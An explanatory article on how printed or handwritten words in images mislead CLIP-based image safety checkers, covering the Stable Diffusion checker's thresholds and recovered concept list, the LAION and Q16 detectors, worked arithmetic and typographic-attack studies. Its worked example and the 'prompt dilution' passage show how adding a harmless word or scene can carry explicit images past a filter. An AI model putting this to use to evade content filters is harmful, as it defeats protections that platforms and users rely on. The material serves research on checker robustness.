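# How words in an image mislead safety checkers built on CLIP

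## What CLIP-based safety checkers are and how words can mislead them

An image safety checker is a program that decides whether a picture is fit to show, store or train on. Online platforms run these checkers on uploads, makers of image generators run them on output, and people who assemble datasets run them on pictures from the web. Many checkers pass the picture to CLIP, a general-purpose model that OpenAI published in 2021, and base their decision on the list of numbers it returns; they contain no detector for bare skin or blood. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared five popular conventional checkers, four of which work this way. The numbers depend both on what the picture shows and on any legible words in it.

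A checker meant to block nudity should pass a picture of a coffee mug with a sexual slur printed on it. But if the slur shifts the numbers CLIP produces for the picture far enough towards sexual content, the checker will block it. The checker could also pass a photograph of a naked person with the word "landscape" in large type along the bottom edge, if the word shifts the photograph's numbers far enough the other way. Few studies have tested safety checkers directly, so it is unclear how often either mistake happens. Much of the argument that words mislead these checkers is inferred from how CLIP behaves in other tasks.

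### How CLIP compares pictures and texts

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. That length is 768 in ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP that several checkers build on. Because both embeddings are in the same space, one can measure how close a picture is to a sentence.

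The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

To train the encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term, to get a broad spread of subjects. Nobody labelled the pictures, so the accompanying text was the only teaching signal. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, and the task was to work out which text belonged to which picture. Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity between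 picture i and text j. Picture i then contributes this amount to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

Here τ is a scaling number that the model learns. A matching term compares each text with the pictures in the same way. The loss is low only when a picture is clearly more similar to its own text than to the 32,767 wrong ones.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories it was never given labels for. It embeds the image and a sentence for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's. If one of the sentences describes nudity, the same method works as a crude safety checker.

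### Why web captions teach CLIP to read

Training rewards anything that helps match a picture with its text, and writing in the picture often helps a great deal. Suppose the picture is a book cover and the caption gives the title. Many of the 32,768 captions in the batch may mention books, but probably only one contains that title. Recognizing a book only narrows the choice, but an encoder that also registers the printed letters can find the right caption. Radford and colleagues list optical character recognition (OCR, the extraction of written text from images) among the tasks CLIP learned in training, though they never set it as a goal.

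*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how often captions repeat words printed in their images. It ran a text-recognition model over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, and found text in 54.6% of the images. In roughly 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one printed word exactly. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near-misses in spelling.

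The builders of this collection had already used OpenAI's CLIP to remove English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. If CLIP gives higher scores to pairs whose captions repeat words in the image, this filter would have kept too many of them. Lin and colleagues therefore also looked at CC12M, a collection made without CLIP filtering. In CC12M, 37% of images contained text and about 6% of caption words exactly matched words in the image. These shares are lower, but they still provide many examples from which a model can learn to read. OpenAI's own training set is private, but *Less is More* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found text in about 40% of the 1.1 billion pairs in a private training set at Apple.

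Lin and colleagues then tested how much the words contribute to the score. They painted over all detected text in the LAION images, kept the captions unchanged, and measured similarity again with one of OpenAI's released models. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.297. To control for the damage from painting, they also painted over patches matching the text areas of other images, which lowered the average only to 0.326. Roughly three quarters of the drop therefore comes from losing the words. A fall of 0.04 is sizeable for CLIP, because matching pairs score only about 0.3 on a scale that runs to 1, and the average pair was less than 0.06 above LAION's cut-off. The size of the lettering mattered little, since small print could dominate a score too.

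The same team found stronger evidence about the cause by training models from scratch, each on 12 million image-caption pairs, and varying only how the pairs were selected. The model trained only on pictures containing text became the best at matching rendered words, but it reached just 12.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising 1,000 kinds of object. The model trained only on pictures without text reached 37.0%, and one trained on a random selection reached 31.4%. These models were trained on far less data than OpenAI's, so the exact numbers should not carry over, but the direction of the effect seems hard to dispute. Cao and colleagues likewise found that a CLIP model trained without pictures containing text was much harder to mislead with added words.

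In the training data, the words printed in an image usually agree with its caption, so relying on them helps CLIP match the two. They can mislead it when they don't describe the scene. Lin and colleagues show a bag with "EMILY" on it, where the name pulls the embedding away from a caption about something else. Cao and colleagues show a duck that CLIP no longer classifies as a duck once someone adds the word "goose". CLIP encodes the scene and the words together in a single vector of 768 numbers, and a CLIP-based checker receives only that vector. It might still be possible to tell the two apart from the vector, and a checker with the right training examples might learn to do so, but the usual way of building one doesn't ensure that it does.

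### The main checkers and why they use CLIP

Four CLIP-based checkers come up again and again in the research:

- The Stable Diffusion safety checker ships with the open image generator of that name and blacks out any picture whose embedding lies too close to one of 17 stored concepts, all of them sexual, as Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code.
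- The LAION NSFW detector ("not safe for work") is a small neural network that turns a CLIP image embedding into a score for sexual content.
- The MultiHeaded classifier, which other papers also call UD or MHD, comes from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023) and has a separate output for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images.
- Q16, by Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, checks whether an image embedding lies closer to a learned text embedding for acceptable content or to one for inappropriate content.

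The fifth checker in *UnsafeBench*, NudeNet, does not use CLIP. Its developers trained a network on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, and the need for so many probably helps explain why others chose CLIP. With CLIP, Schramowski and colleagues needed 60 labelled images to get above 90% accuracy on their test data, and about 1,500 to reach 96%. The MultiHeaded classifier was trained on 800. The stored concepts in the Stable Diffusion checker are embeddings of text, so it needs no labelled pictures to define what is unsafe, though somebody still has to set the thresholds (the scores above which it blocks).

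CLIP-based checkers also take little time and money to run, especially where the embeddings already exist. The appendix to *LAION-5B*, which describes a dataset of 5.8 billion image-text pairs from the non-profit organisation LAION, reports that computing the image embeddings took a week on 32 high-end graphics processors. LAION could then search and group the whole collection using the stored embeddings, and it used them to produce its NSFW and watermark tags. The detector is a download of about 20 MB, according to *NSFW Filter*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's data-preparation software, and it accepts only embeddings, not raw images. By contrast, Qu and colleagues paid about $20 and waited 50 minutes for GPT-4V, a large model that can discuss images, to classify 1,000 pictures. At that price, classifying LAION's collection would have cost over $100 million.

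LAION's team gathered part of its training data for NSFW tagging by searching for images close to certain keywords in CLIP's embedding space. If CLIP responds to written words in images, a search for "porn" can return pictures that merely contain the word, and these would then serve as examples of sexual content. This is an inference from the procedure, and the appendix gives no count of such pictures.

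### Misses, false alarms and the policy behind them

A miss (false negative) is an image that breaks the stated policy but that the checker passes. A false alarm (false positive) is an image that the policy allows but that the checker blocks. The policy matters for images with overlaid text because the same decision, on the same image with the same score, can be wrong under one policy and right under another. For example, blocking the mug with the slur is a false alarm under a policy against nudity but correct under a policy against offensive text, where passing it would be a miss.

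Researchers have worked under both kinds of policy. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had image generators draw insults and sexual terms inside otherwise ordinary pictures, and they count it as a success when a checker flags one. Someone who only wants to block nudity could count the same flags as false alarms. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a list of bad words would not be enough, because the surroundings can change what a phrase means. For example, "yellow fever" refers to a disease on a hospital wall but may be a crude sexual remark next to people of a certain ethnicity.

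Q16 covers the widest range of content of the four checkers. Its name refers to a question for dataset builders about whether their data might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety". When Schramowski and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, it flagged pictures with offensive writing, including one of a pay phone, which was right for its purpose. They add that what counts as inappropriate depends on the user and the task. The Stable Diffusion checker covers only sexual content. Rando and colleagues found that it let all their violent and gory images through, which is hardly a mistake given its scope but is a serious gap for a site that bans gore.

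People still disagree about which images are unsafe, even with a written policy. In *UnsafeBench*, three annotators used definitions of 11 unsafe categories to label images as safe, unsafe or unusable. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Any checker's error rate is therefore somewhat uncertain, because it depends on labels that people disagree about.

Checkers also make mistakes that have no obvious connection with words in the image. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes a harmless request for dolphins that returned a blacked-out image. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, but it never blocked the same request with Joe Biden or "a man". A false alarm on a picture containing an alarming word is therefore weak evidence that the word caused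 it. Showing that it did requires running the checker on the same picture with and without the word.

### Deliberate overlays and ordinary text

From here on, "overlaid words" means any legible words inside the picture, whether someone added them afterwards, photographed them or had an image generator draw them. Using them to make a model misjudge what the picture shows is a typographic attack. The image encoder receives only pixels and has no information about motive, but motive matters a great deal when judging the evidence. An attacker can pick the most effective word, try several positions and keep the version that gets through, whereas nobody chose the words on a shop sign or in a news photo's caption to fool a checker. Tests with chosen words therefore measure something closer to the worst case, and they cannot be turned into an everyday error rate without knowing what words ordinary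 pictures contain.

Checkers sometimes also need to take ordinary text in an image into account. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink Instagram image with a Portuguese title about the signs of breast cancer and eight photographs, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook's automated system removed it, although the company's nudity rules made an explicit exception for breast cancer awareness. The Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal and noted that the system had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in the picture. The post predates the publication of CLIP, so it is not evidence about CLIP-based checkers. But it does show a problem with the simplest remedy, a checker that ignores all writing, because the writing made this picture permissible. The company improved its detection of such text in July 2021. In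 one 30-day period in early 2023, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the change helped send 2,500 additional posts to human reviewers that the system would previously have removed.

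## What the checkers' code and arithmetic imply

A word in a picture can change a checker's decision only by changing the picture's embedding. How much the embedding has to change depends on the rule the checker uses to turn an embedding into a decision, and the rules of the four main CLIP-based checkers are public. Anyone can therefore work out whether a checker would still block a picture if its similarity to "nude" fell from 0.21 to 0.18. It is harder to know how far a printed word would move that similarity, because that depends on CLIP's image encoder and can't be determined from the checker's code.

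### The Stable Diffusion checker step by step

The checker runs after the image generator finishes a picture and before the user sees it. Hugging Face (2023), a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them, implements the whole procedure in a 137-line file.

First the picture goes through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which outputs an embedding of 768 numbers. According to *LAION-5B*, encoders of this design take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Most generated pictures are larger, so the software shrinks them, and lettering that becomes illegible as a result can't affect the later steps.

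The code then compares the embedding with 17 stored vectors, each of them the text embedding of a sexual word or phrase. The function that does this has the name "cosine_distance", but it returns cosine similarity, so a larger number means a closer match. Each concept cᵢ has its own threshold tᵢ, between 0.18 and 0.22, and gets a score:

scoreᵢ = cos(image, cᵢ) − tᵢ + δ

Here δ is an adjustment that is normally 0. The checker blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. In the 2022 version of the code that Boykis reproduces, it does this by setting every pixel to zero, which leaves a black rectangle, and the user gets a warning with advice to try another prompt.

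The code rounds each score to three decimals before testing it, so a picture whose score exceeds a threshold by 0.0004 still passes. A second version of the function in the same file skips the rounding and would block that picture. The two versions give different results only for pictures very close to a threshold.

Web pictures and their own captions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, or an angle of 73 degrees, which helps explain why the checker's thresholds are around 0.2 on a scale that runs to 1. With a threshold of 0.19, the checker blocks pictures whose embeddings are up to 79 degrees from that of the word "nude", which is almost a right angle. A borderline picture therefore scores only about 0.1 below a typical good match, so a change of 0.02 in similarity can matter a lot.

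Three more stored vectors, each with its own threshold, represent depictions of children. The code labels them "special care" concepts. A match with one of them never blocks a picture by itself, but it raises δ to 0.01 for all 17 sexual concepts, effectively lowering their thresholds by 0.01. For example, a beach photo with a similarity of 0.185 to "naked", where the threshold is 0.19, scores −0.005 and passes. If the photo also matches "young child", its score rises to 0.005 and the checker blocks it. Qu and colleagues' count of 20 sensitive concepts in this checker is right only if it includes these three.

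In Hugging Face's code, the adjustment starts at 0 and becomes 0.01 after a picture matches a special-care concept. According to a comment next to the starting value, a higher value gives a stronger filter "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". Bumblebee, a separate version of the checker for the programming language Elixir, works the same way, with the comment "Use a lower threshold if an image has any sensitive concept". The best-known description of the adjustment, by Rando and colleagues, is correct in the main text, but the pseudocode in the appendix reverses the two values, which would make the checker more lenient towards pictures of children.

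The special-care test uses the same embedding as the other 17 tests, so words in an image could affect it too. A birthday banner with the words "little girl" might trigger it. That would tighten the other 17 tests by 0.01, whoever was in the photo.

### The words behind the stored concepts

The code contains the 17 concepts only as vectors, without the words that produced them. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. In September 2022 the checker also had no model card, which usually describes what a model is for and where it fails. Its download page, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, now has one.

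Rando and colleagues recovered the words with a dictionary attack, a technique for guessing passwords from their scrambled versions. They assembled a list from the 10,000 most common English words, the names of large Reddit forums, two collections of obscenities and one of body parts. They ran every entry through CLIP's text encoder and looked for a similarity of 1 with a stored vector. When no single word matched a vector, they guessed phrases from the ten closest words and found "naked breast" and "explicit content" this way. Running the list took about a minute on a rented graphics processor.

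They matched 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and two of the three special-care concepts. After publishing, they learned that the plain list was sitting in a LAION repository that the checker's developers had never pointed to. It confirmed their matches and supplied the three missing phrases. These are the 17 concepts:

| Threshold | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | sexual |
| 0.19 | nude, naked, nsfw, porn, dick, vagina, explicit content, uncensored, fuck |
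| 0.20 | areola |
| 0.21 | sex, 18+, nipples, naked breast, visible nipples |
| 0.22 | naked child |

The special-care concepts are "little girl" (0.19), "young girl" (0.20) and "young child" (0.22).

All 17 terms are sexual. Most name a body part, a state of undress or sex itself, but "nsfw", "18+", "uncensored" and "explicit content" are labels that people attach to material. These labels don't name anything visible, so CLIP can only have learned from web captions which pictures tend to go with them, and these associations can be strange. The harmless pictures of Donald Trump that Rando and colleagues show all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". Two abstract images shared by a Twitter user matched "nude" and a special-care concept, and one also matched "vagina".

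The labels also appear on harmless things. Bars put "18+" on the door, and music albums carry warnings about explicit content. CLIP's training makes it likely that the embedding of a picture of a printed word lies close to the text embedding of the same word. If it does, the checker may flag these signs and album covers by mistake. Rando and colleagues report no test of this, so for now it is a prediction based on the list of labels.

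### Checkers that learn where to draw the line

Developers trained the other three CLIP-based checkers on pictures labelled safe or unsafe. These checkers use the boundary learned from those pictures instead of a list of forbidden words.

LAION's first detector for sexual content was an ordinary image classifier that worked on pixels. The team then switched to a small network that takes CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings as input. It had collected about 682,000 training pictures, mostly by keyword search in CLIP's embedding space, and had added art from WikiArt and drawings from Danbooru, an anime image site. *LAION-5B* lists 369,507 neutral pictures, 207,969 pornographic ones, 39,026 drawings, 37,914 "sexy" pictures and 28,134 examples of hentai (sexual anime). Neutral pictures and drawings count as safe and the rest as unsafe, so about 40% of the collection is unsafe. The error rates in *LAION-5B*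 are for the pixel-based classifier. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a study of hateful content in LAION's datasets, says LAION reported an accuracy of 0.961 for the CLIP-based one on 3,000 hand-labelled pictures.

The network itself is simple. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, a reference page for the company's version of the code, lists its layers. The network standardises the 768 numbers with a stored mean and variance and passes them through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to a single output z. Between layers, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. At the end a sigmoid function turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

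score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The layers contain about 214,000 trainable parameters. A file storing that many would be much closer to 1.09 MB, the size of the file in abhishek-kumar's *CLIP-based-NSFW-Detector*, a copy of LAION's repository, than to the 20 MB given in NVIDIA's other documentation. The repository has separate detectors for two other versions of CLIP because each version has its own embedding space, and a detector trained in one doesn't work in another.

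Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. NVIDIA uses 0.5 by default and recommends looking at a sample of scores before choosing a value. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), which compares several image classifiers, uses 0.7 for a classifier of this type. A word that raises a safe picture's score from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore cause a false alarm at NVIDIA's default threshold but not at 0.7.

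The MultiHeaded classifier was trained on far less data. *Unsafe Diffusion* took 200 generated pictures from each of four sets of prompts, labelled all 800, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. The 800 included 580 safe pictures, 68 disturbing, 50 political, 48 sexually explicit, 45 violent and 35 hateful, with some pictures in more than one category. If each category was split in the same proportion, the part that detects sexual content was trained on fewer than 30 positive examples. Each of the five unsafe categories has its own two-layer network on top of the CLIP embedding, and the classifier labels a picture unsafe if any of the five networks does.

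Q16 learns only two vectors, which total 1,536 numbers for ViT-L/14. Schramowski's team started with the text embeddings of two sentences of the form "This image is about something positive" and "… negative". Training then changed these embeddings directly and left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged, so the learned vectors need not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

The examples came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a set of 2,941 pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 pictures with an average rating below 2.5 as negative examples and the 712 above 3.5 as positive ones. For their survey of ImageNet, they counted only pictures below 1.5 as negative, a threshold they found conservative but reliable. What Q16 classifies as inappropriate therefore depends partly on those raters, as its developers acknowledge.

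One can read the Stable Diffusion checker's list of concepts and guess which printed words are risky. A detector with a learned boundary, such as LAION's, has no such list, and its response to words depends on the lettering in its training pictures. If lettering is common in LAION's neutral training pictures and rare in the pornographic ones, the detector could learn to treat any lettering as a sign of safety. It could at the same time learn to treat the names of adult websites as a sign of sexual content, if many of the pornographic pictures carry them.

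The MultiHeaded classifier's training pictures probably contained few legible words. Its developers noticed that raw posts from the forum 4chan made poor prompts and led to pictures with random letters, so they kept only posts with the grammar of ordinary captions. A classifier trained on almost no readable text can't learn to distinguish a slur printed on a mug from what the slur refers to, so it relies on how CLIP represents the word.

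### A worked example with assumed numbers

A small model illustrates how the same mechanism can produce both mistakes in the Stable Diffusion checker. CLIP's image encoder is a deep network, and it may not add up a scene and a word as neatly as this model does.

Let u be the embedding of a picture before anyone adds a word, w a vector for the word's contribution, and c a stored concept. All three have length 1. Assume that the word enters with half the weight of the picture:

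new embedding = (u + 0.5w) / L

L is the length of u + 0.5w, and dividing by it brings the new embedding back to length 1. Assume also that u·w = 0.3, meaning that the picture and the word already point in somewhat similar directions. Then

L = √(1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5²) = √1.55 ≈ 1.245

and the new similarity to the concept is

(u·c + 0.5 w·c) / 1.245

This example uses the threshold for "nude", 0.19, and ignores the other 16 concepts for now. An unsafe picture has u·c = 0.21, so the checker blocks it. Someone then adds a harmless word with w·c = 0.05. The similarity falls to (0.21 + 0.025) / 1.245 = 0.189, and the picture passes.

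A safe picture with u·c = 0.14 is well below the threshold. Adding an alarming word with w·c = 0.28 raises its similarity to (0.14 + 0.14) / 1.245 = 0.225, and the checker blocks it.

In the first case, the word adds 0.020 to the score, but the total still falls because dividing by L shrinks the picture's original contribution by about 20%, from 0.21 to 0.169. With these numbers, a word lowers the score if its similarity to the concept is less than about half the picture's. A word faintly related to sex can therefore still help an unsafe picture pass, although here the word's similarity must be below about 0.053 to bring the picture under the threshold.

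The word turns the whole embedding by about 22 degrees. Only a small part of that turn matters for the decision, since moving the embedding just over one degree further from the concept lowers the similarity from 0.21 to 0.19.

The weight of 0.5 is a guess, and the outcome depends on it:

| Weight of the word | Unsafe picture with harmless word | Safe picture with alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.204, blocked | 0.182, passes |
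| 0.5 | 0.189, passes | 0.225, blocked |
| 1.0 | 0.161, passes | 0.260, blocked |

At a weight of 0.2 the checker gets both pictures right, and at 0.5 or more it gets both wrong. The result also depends on how far a picture's score starts from the threshold. A more explicit picture that starts at 0.25 would still score 0.221 after the harmless word is added at a weight of 0.5. Only a larger weight, or a word with negative similarity to the concept, would bring the score below 0.19.

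The miss also depends on the assumption that u·w = 0.3. If the picture and word vectors were at right angles instead, L would be only 1.118 and the unsafe picture would score 0.210, so the checker would still block it. The safe picture's score would rise to 0.250, so the false alarm is more robust than the miss, at least in this model.

### One concept is enough to block

The other 16 concepts make a miss harder still. The Stable Diffusion checker blocks a picture when its highest score is above zero, so an alarming word causes a false alarm if it pushes any one of the 17 concepts over its threshold, while a harmless word causes a miss only if all 17 end up at or below theirs.

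Suppose the unsafe picture from the example also has a similarity of 0.205 to "sexual", and the harmless word is as far from "sexual" as it is from "nude". Adding the word lowers the picture's similarity to "nude" to 0.189, just under the threshold of 0.19. Its similarity to "sexual" falls to 0.185, which is still above the threshold of 0.18, so the checker still blocks the picture.

The 17 concepts overlap a great deal, so a miss isn't 17 times as hard to cause as a false alarm. When Rando and colleagues tried to identify "visible nipples", their closest guess was "nipples", with a similarity of 0.95, and "nipples" is also one of the 17. A word that turns the embedding away from one of these two will usually turn it away from the other. Dividing by L also reduces the picture's contribution to every score, so a single irrelevant word can lower them all.

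It also doesn't follow that false alarms are more common than misses. A comment in Bumblebee's code describes the thresholds as "hand-engineered", and whoever chose them could have set them high enough to keep false alarms rare, which would cause more misses. The asymmetry is in what a word has to do to a given picture to cause each kind of error, but the error rates also depend on where the thresholds are and what pictures people submit.

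The MultiHeaded classifier has a similar asymmetry, with five categories instead of 17 concepts. Its categories differ more from one another, which may give words more ways to mislead it. A politician's name on a picture of a cake could trigger the political category even if it triggers none of the other four, which would be a false alarm under a policy against nudity and gore. An operator who cares only about sexual content can avoid this by reading only that category's output. The LAION detector has a single score and Q16 makes a single comparison, so neither has this asymmetry.

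### Turning away from a concept

The harmless word in the example has nothing to do with safety. A word that means "safe" has no special advantage, because the Stable Diffusion checker stores no safe concept to compare a picture with. "Landscape", a day of the week or the name of a shop would work as well, if CLIP places it far enough from all 17 concepts. The word "safe" might work less well, since "nsfw" is short for "not safe for work".

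Rando and colleagues saw something similar with objects in place of words. Many direct requests for sexual pictures returned a black rectangle. But when they asked for a billboard above a street that showed a naked man in an explicit pose, the result was explicit and got past the checker about half the time. They call this "prompt dilution" and explain that an embedding of many details, only some of them sexual, lies quite far from the embedding of "nudity" alone. This observation of the actual checker fits the arithmetic well, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because each request produces a different picture and a naked man on a distant billboard also takes up less of the frame. The added content was also a street scene, so the result doesn't show that a printed word would dilute a picture as effectively.

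Q16 should respond differently, because it compares two similarities. Write d for its negative vector minus its positive one, after scaling both to length 1. Q16 calls a picture inappropriate when u·d is above zero. In the same illustrative model, adding a word changes this to

(u·d + 0.5 w·d) / L > 0

L is always positive, so dividing by it never changes the answer. A word that is equally similar to both vectors has no effect on the answer, however much it dilutes the picture. To make an inappropriate picture pass as acceptable, the word has to be more similar to the positive vector than to the negative one, by enough to outweigh the scene. If u·d is 0.02, for example, w·d must be below −0.04. The same holds for any rule that compares an unsafe concept directly with a safe one, with no extra threshold. "Landscape" might still work on Q16, but only if it is closer to what the raters found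 morally good.

An alarming word has to push an image in the opposite direction, toward being flagged, and Q16 may well be sensitive to such words. In ImageNet, it flagged a picture of an office file whose label mentioned child pornography. The label is the most likely reason, but nobody reports running Q16 on a picture of the same file without it.

With the LAION detector and the MultiHeaded classifier, the same word might raise one picture's score and lower another's, because their small networks are not tied to one direction in the embedding space. Someone with a network's weights can calculate which small change to a given picture's embedding would lower its score fastest, but this calculation doesn't show whether any printed word produces that change.

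How often words flip a decision depends on how close explicit pictures score to the thresholds and how far the words shift those scores, and the code shows neither. Harmless words will rarely get explicit pictures through if most score far above the thresholds, but could do so often if many score within 0.02 of them. Rando and colleagues publish the thresholds but no distribution of scores. The size of the shift is also uncertain. In the painting-over test by Lin and colleagues, the loss of the words accounted for a fall of about 0.03 in similarity. A fall of that size would take the unsafe picture in the example from 0.21 to 0.18, below the checker's threshold for "nude". But many of the captions in that test repeated the erased words, so similarity to "nude" may move much less when someone writes "landscape" across a picture.

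## General tests of CLIP with misleading words

Most measurements of how words in an image affect CLIP come from object recognition. A researcher puts the word "taxi" next to a clock, gives CLIP a list of labels and checks whether CLIP still picks "clock". Some of these tests use ViT-L/14, the encoder behind several safety checkers, so they show fairly directly that words change the embedding those checkers receive. But object recognition tests are a poor guide to how often a checker goes wrong, because most checkers don't pick from a list of labels.

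### Early tests at OpenAI

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that the model was learning to read and proposed attacking it with words, according to the contributor notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* by Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021). Their study examined individual neurons, the units whose outputs the image encoder combines into an embedding. Many of these neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". Another, which the team calls a "toxic" neuron, responds to hate speech and sexual content. If a checker's nudity score depends on a neuron like that, a printed slur could raise it.

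The team wrote wrong names on household objects by hand and found that this often changed CLIP's classification. To get success rates, they then pasted text onto 1,000 ImageNet pictures, always in the same eight places, and counted a success when the top class became the one they were aiming for. In one example, CLIP's top guess for a picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" written across the picture, that fell to 1.5% and "pizza" rose to 83.7%. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* lists these results among others:

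| Text added | Class aimed for | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7 to 8% of the pixels, but the team hand-picked these cases. They found some of the words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, and others by trying short class names and keeping the ones that worked. OpenAI attributes the piggy bank result to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs.

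These figures come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled pictures with CLIP's image features as input. It doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. LAION's NSFW detector and the MultiHeaded classifier have much the same design, but with a small network in place of the probe's single layer. Training a classifier on labelled pictures therefore doesn't by itself protect it from misleading words. However, the encoder tested was a mid-sized early version of CLIP, not ViT-L/14.

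CLIP's neurons responded to "thank you" in French, German and Spanish, but Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that activated neurons for its meaning. Chinese or Arabic lettering activated neurons for the associated region. An obscenity in one of these scripts might therefore cause fewer false alarms than the same word in English, although it would still change the embedding.

### Photographs with sticky notes

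*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses handwriting in real scenes instead of pasted text. Nine people, each with a different phone, photographed objects in homes, shops and streets. They put a sticky note beside each object with an unrelated English word, or sometimes a phrase such as "no left turn", written on it. The 1,162 photographs include 660 different objects and 206 different words.

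Each photograph has two edited copies. In one, the team painted over the handwriting in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a standard computer font, in the colour of the original ink. The note is in all three images, so any difference in results must come from the lettering, not from what the note covers.

The test has only two candidates, the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would be right half the time. The team put each candidate into 32 sentence templates, such as "a bad photo of a clock", and averaged the text embeddings. The model's answer is the candidate with the higher cosine similarity to the picture.

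Across 99 models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed words by 36. Handwriting barely affected the accuracy of 13 models, all trained on comparatively little data, probably because they had never learned to read words in images. Without those 13, the average drop for handwriting would be about 30 points.

OpenAI's own models did far worse than the average:

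| Encoder | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 86.5% | 80.1% |

SigLIP is a later relative of CLIP with a different training objective. The third row matters most here because the Stable Diffusion checker and the LAION detector use this encoder. For about 60% of the photographs with handwritten notes and 73% of those with printed ones, the picture's embedding was closer to the word than to the object. The same encoder's accuracy was 40% and 37% on two older collections of photographs built to test repairs to CLIP, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how this team took its pictures.

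Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that printed text is a good stand-in for handwriting, but their results show that it misleads models more often. Among models with over 90% accuracy on blank notes, handwriting misled the model on about 359 photographs on average, and printing the same word misled it on 341 of those. Printing also misled it on another 154 photographs where handwriting had failed. Experiments with pasted text therefore overstate the effect of a handwritten sign. The printed figures are probably the better guide for captions, memes and watermarks.

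### Why some encoders are easier to mislead

Accuracy on the handwritten notes depended heavily on training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across ten ViT-B/16 models that the open-source project OpenCLIP trained in the same way on different datasets. Filtering a dataset with CLIP is suspected of favouring captions that repeat printed words, and the results are consistent with this. A model trained on an unfiltered pool of web pictures got 89%, while one trained only on the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had scored as similar got 71%. Models trained on pools filtered without CLIP got 90% or more, so filtering in itself was not the problem. The larger ViT-L/14 models show the same pattern, with 75% for an unfiltered pool and 58% for a CLIP-filtered one.

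Studies disagree on whether larger models are easier to mislead. Westerhoff and colleagues found no link between a model's size and its accuracy on the notes. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, found that larger models were easier to mislead with text, and attributed this to their being better at reading. However, the models they compared, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, also differ in how they divide a picture. Each cuts it into square patches, and the number at the end of the model's name is the width of a patch in pixels. In the table above, nearly all of the fall for handwriting comes between OpenAI's B/32 and B/16, which are both "base" models but use different patches. The much larger L/14 is no worse than B/16. Smaller patches therefore seem a likelier explanation than model size, and Westerhoff and colleagues did find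 that they generally went with lower accuracy, with some exceptions.

They also found that accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that small print could dominate a similarity score. The two teams measured different things, since Lin's pictures came with captions that often repeated the print, but it is unclear how much the size of the lettering affects a checker.

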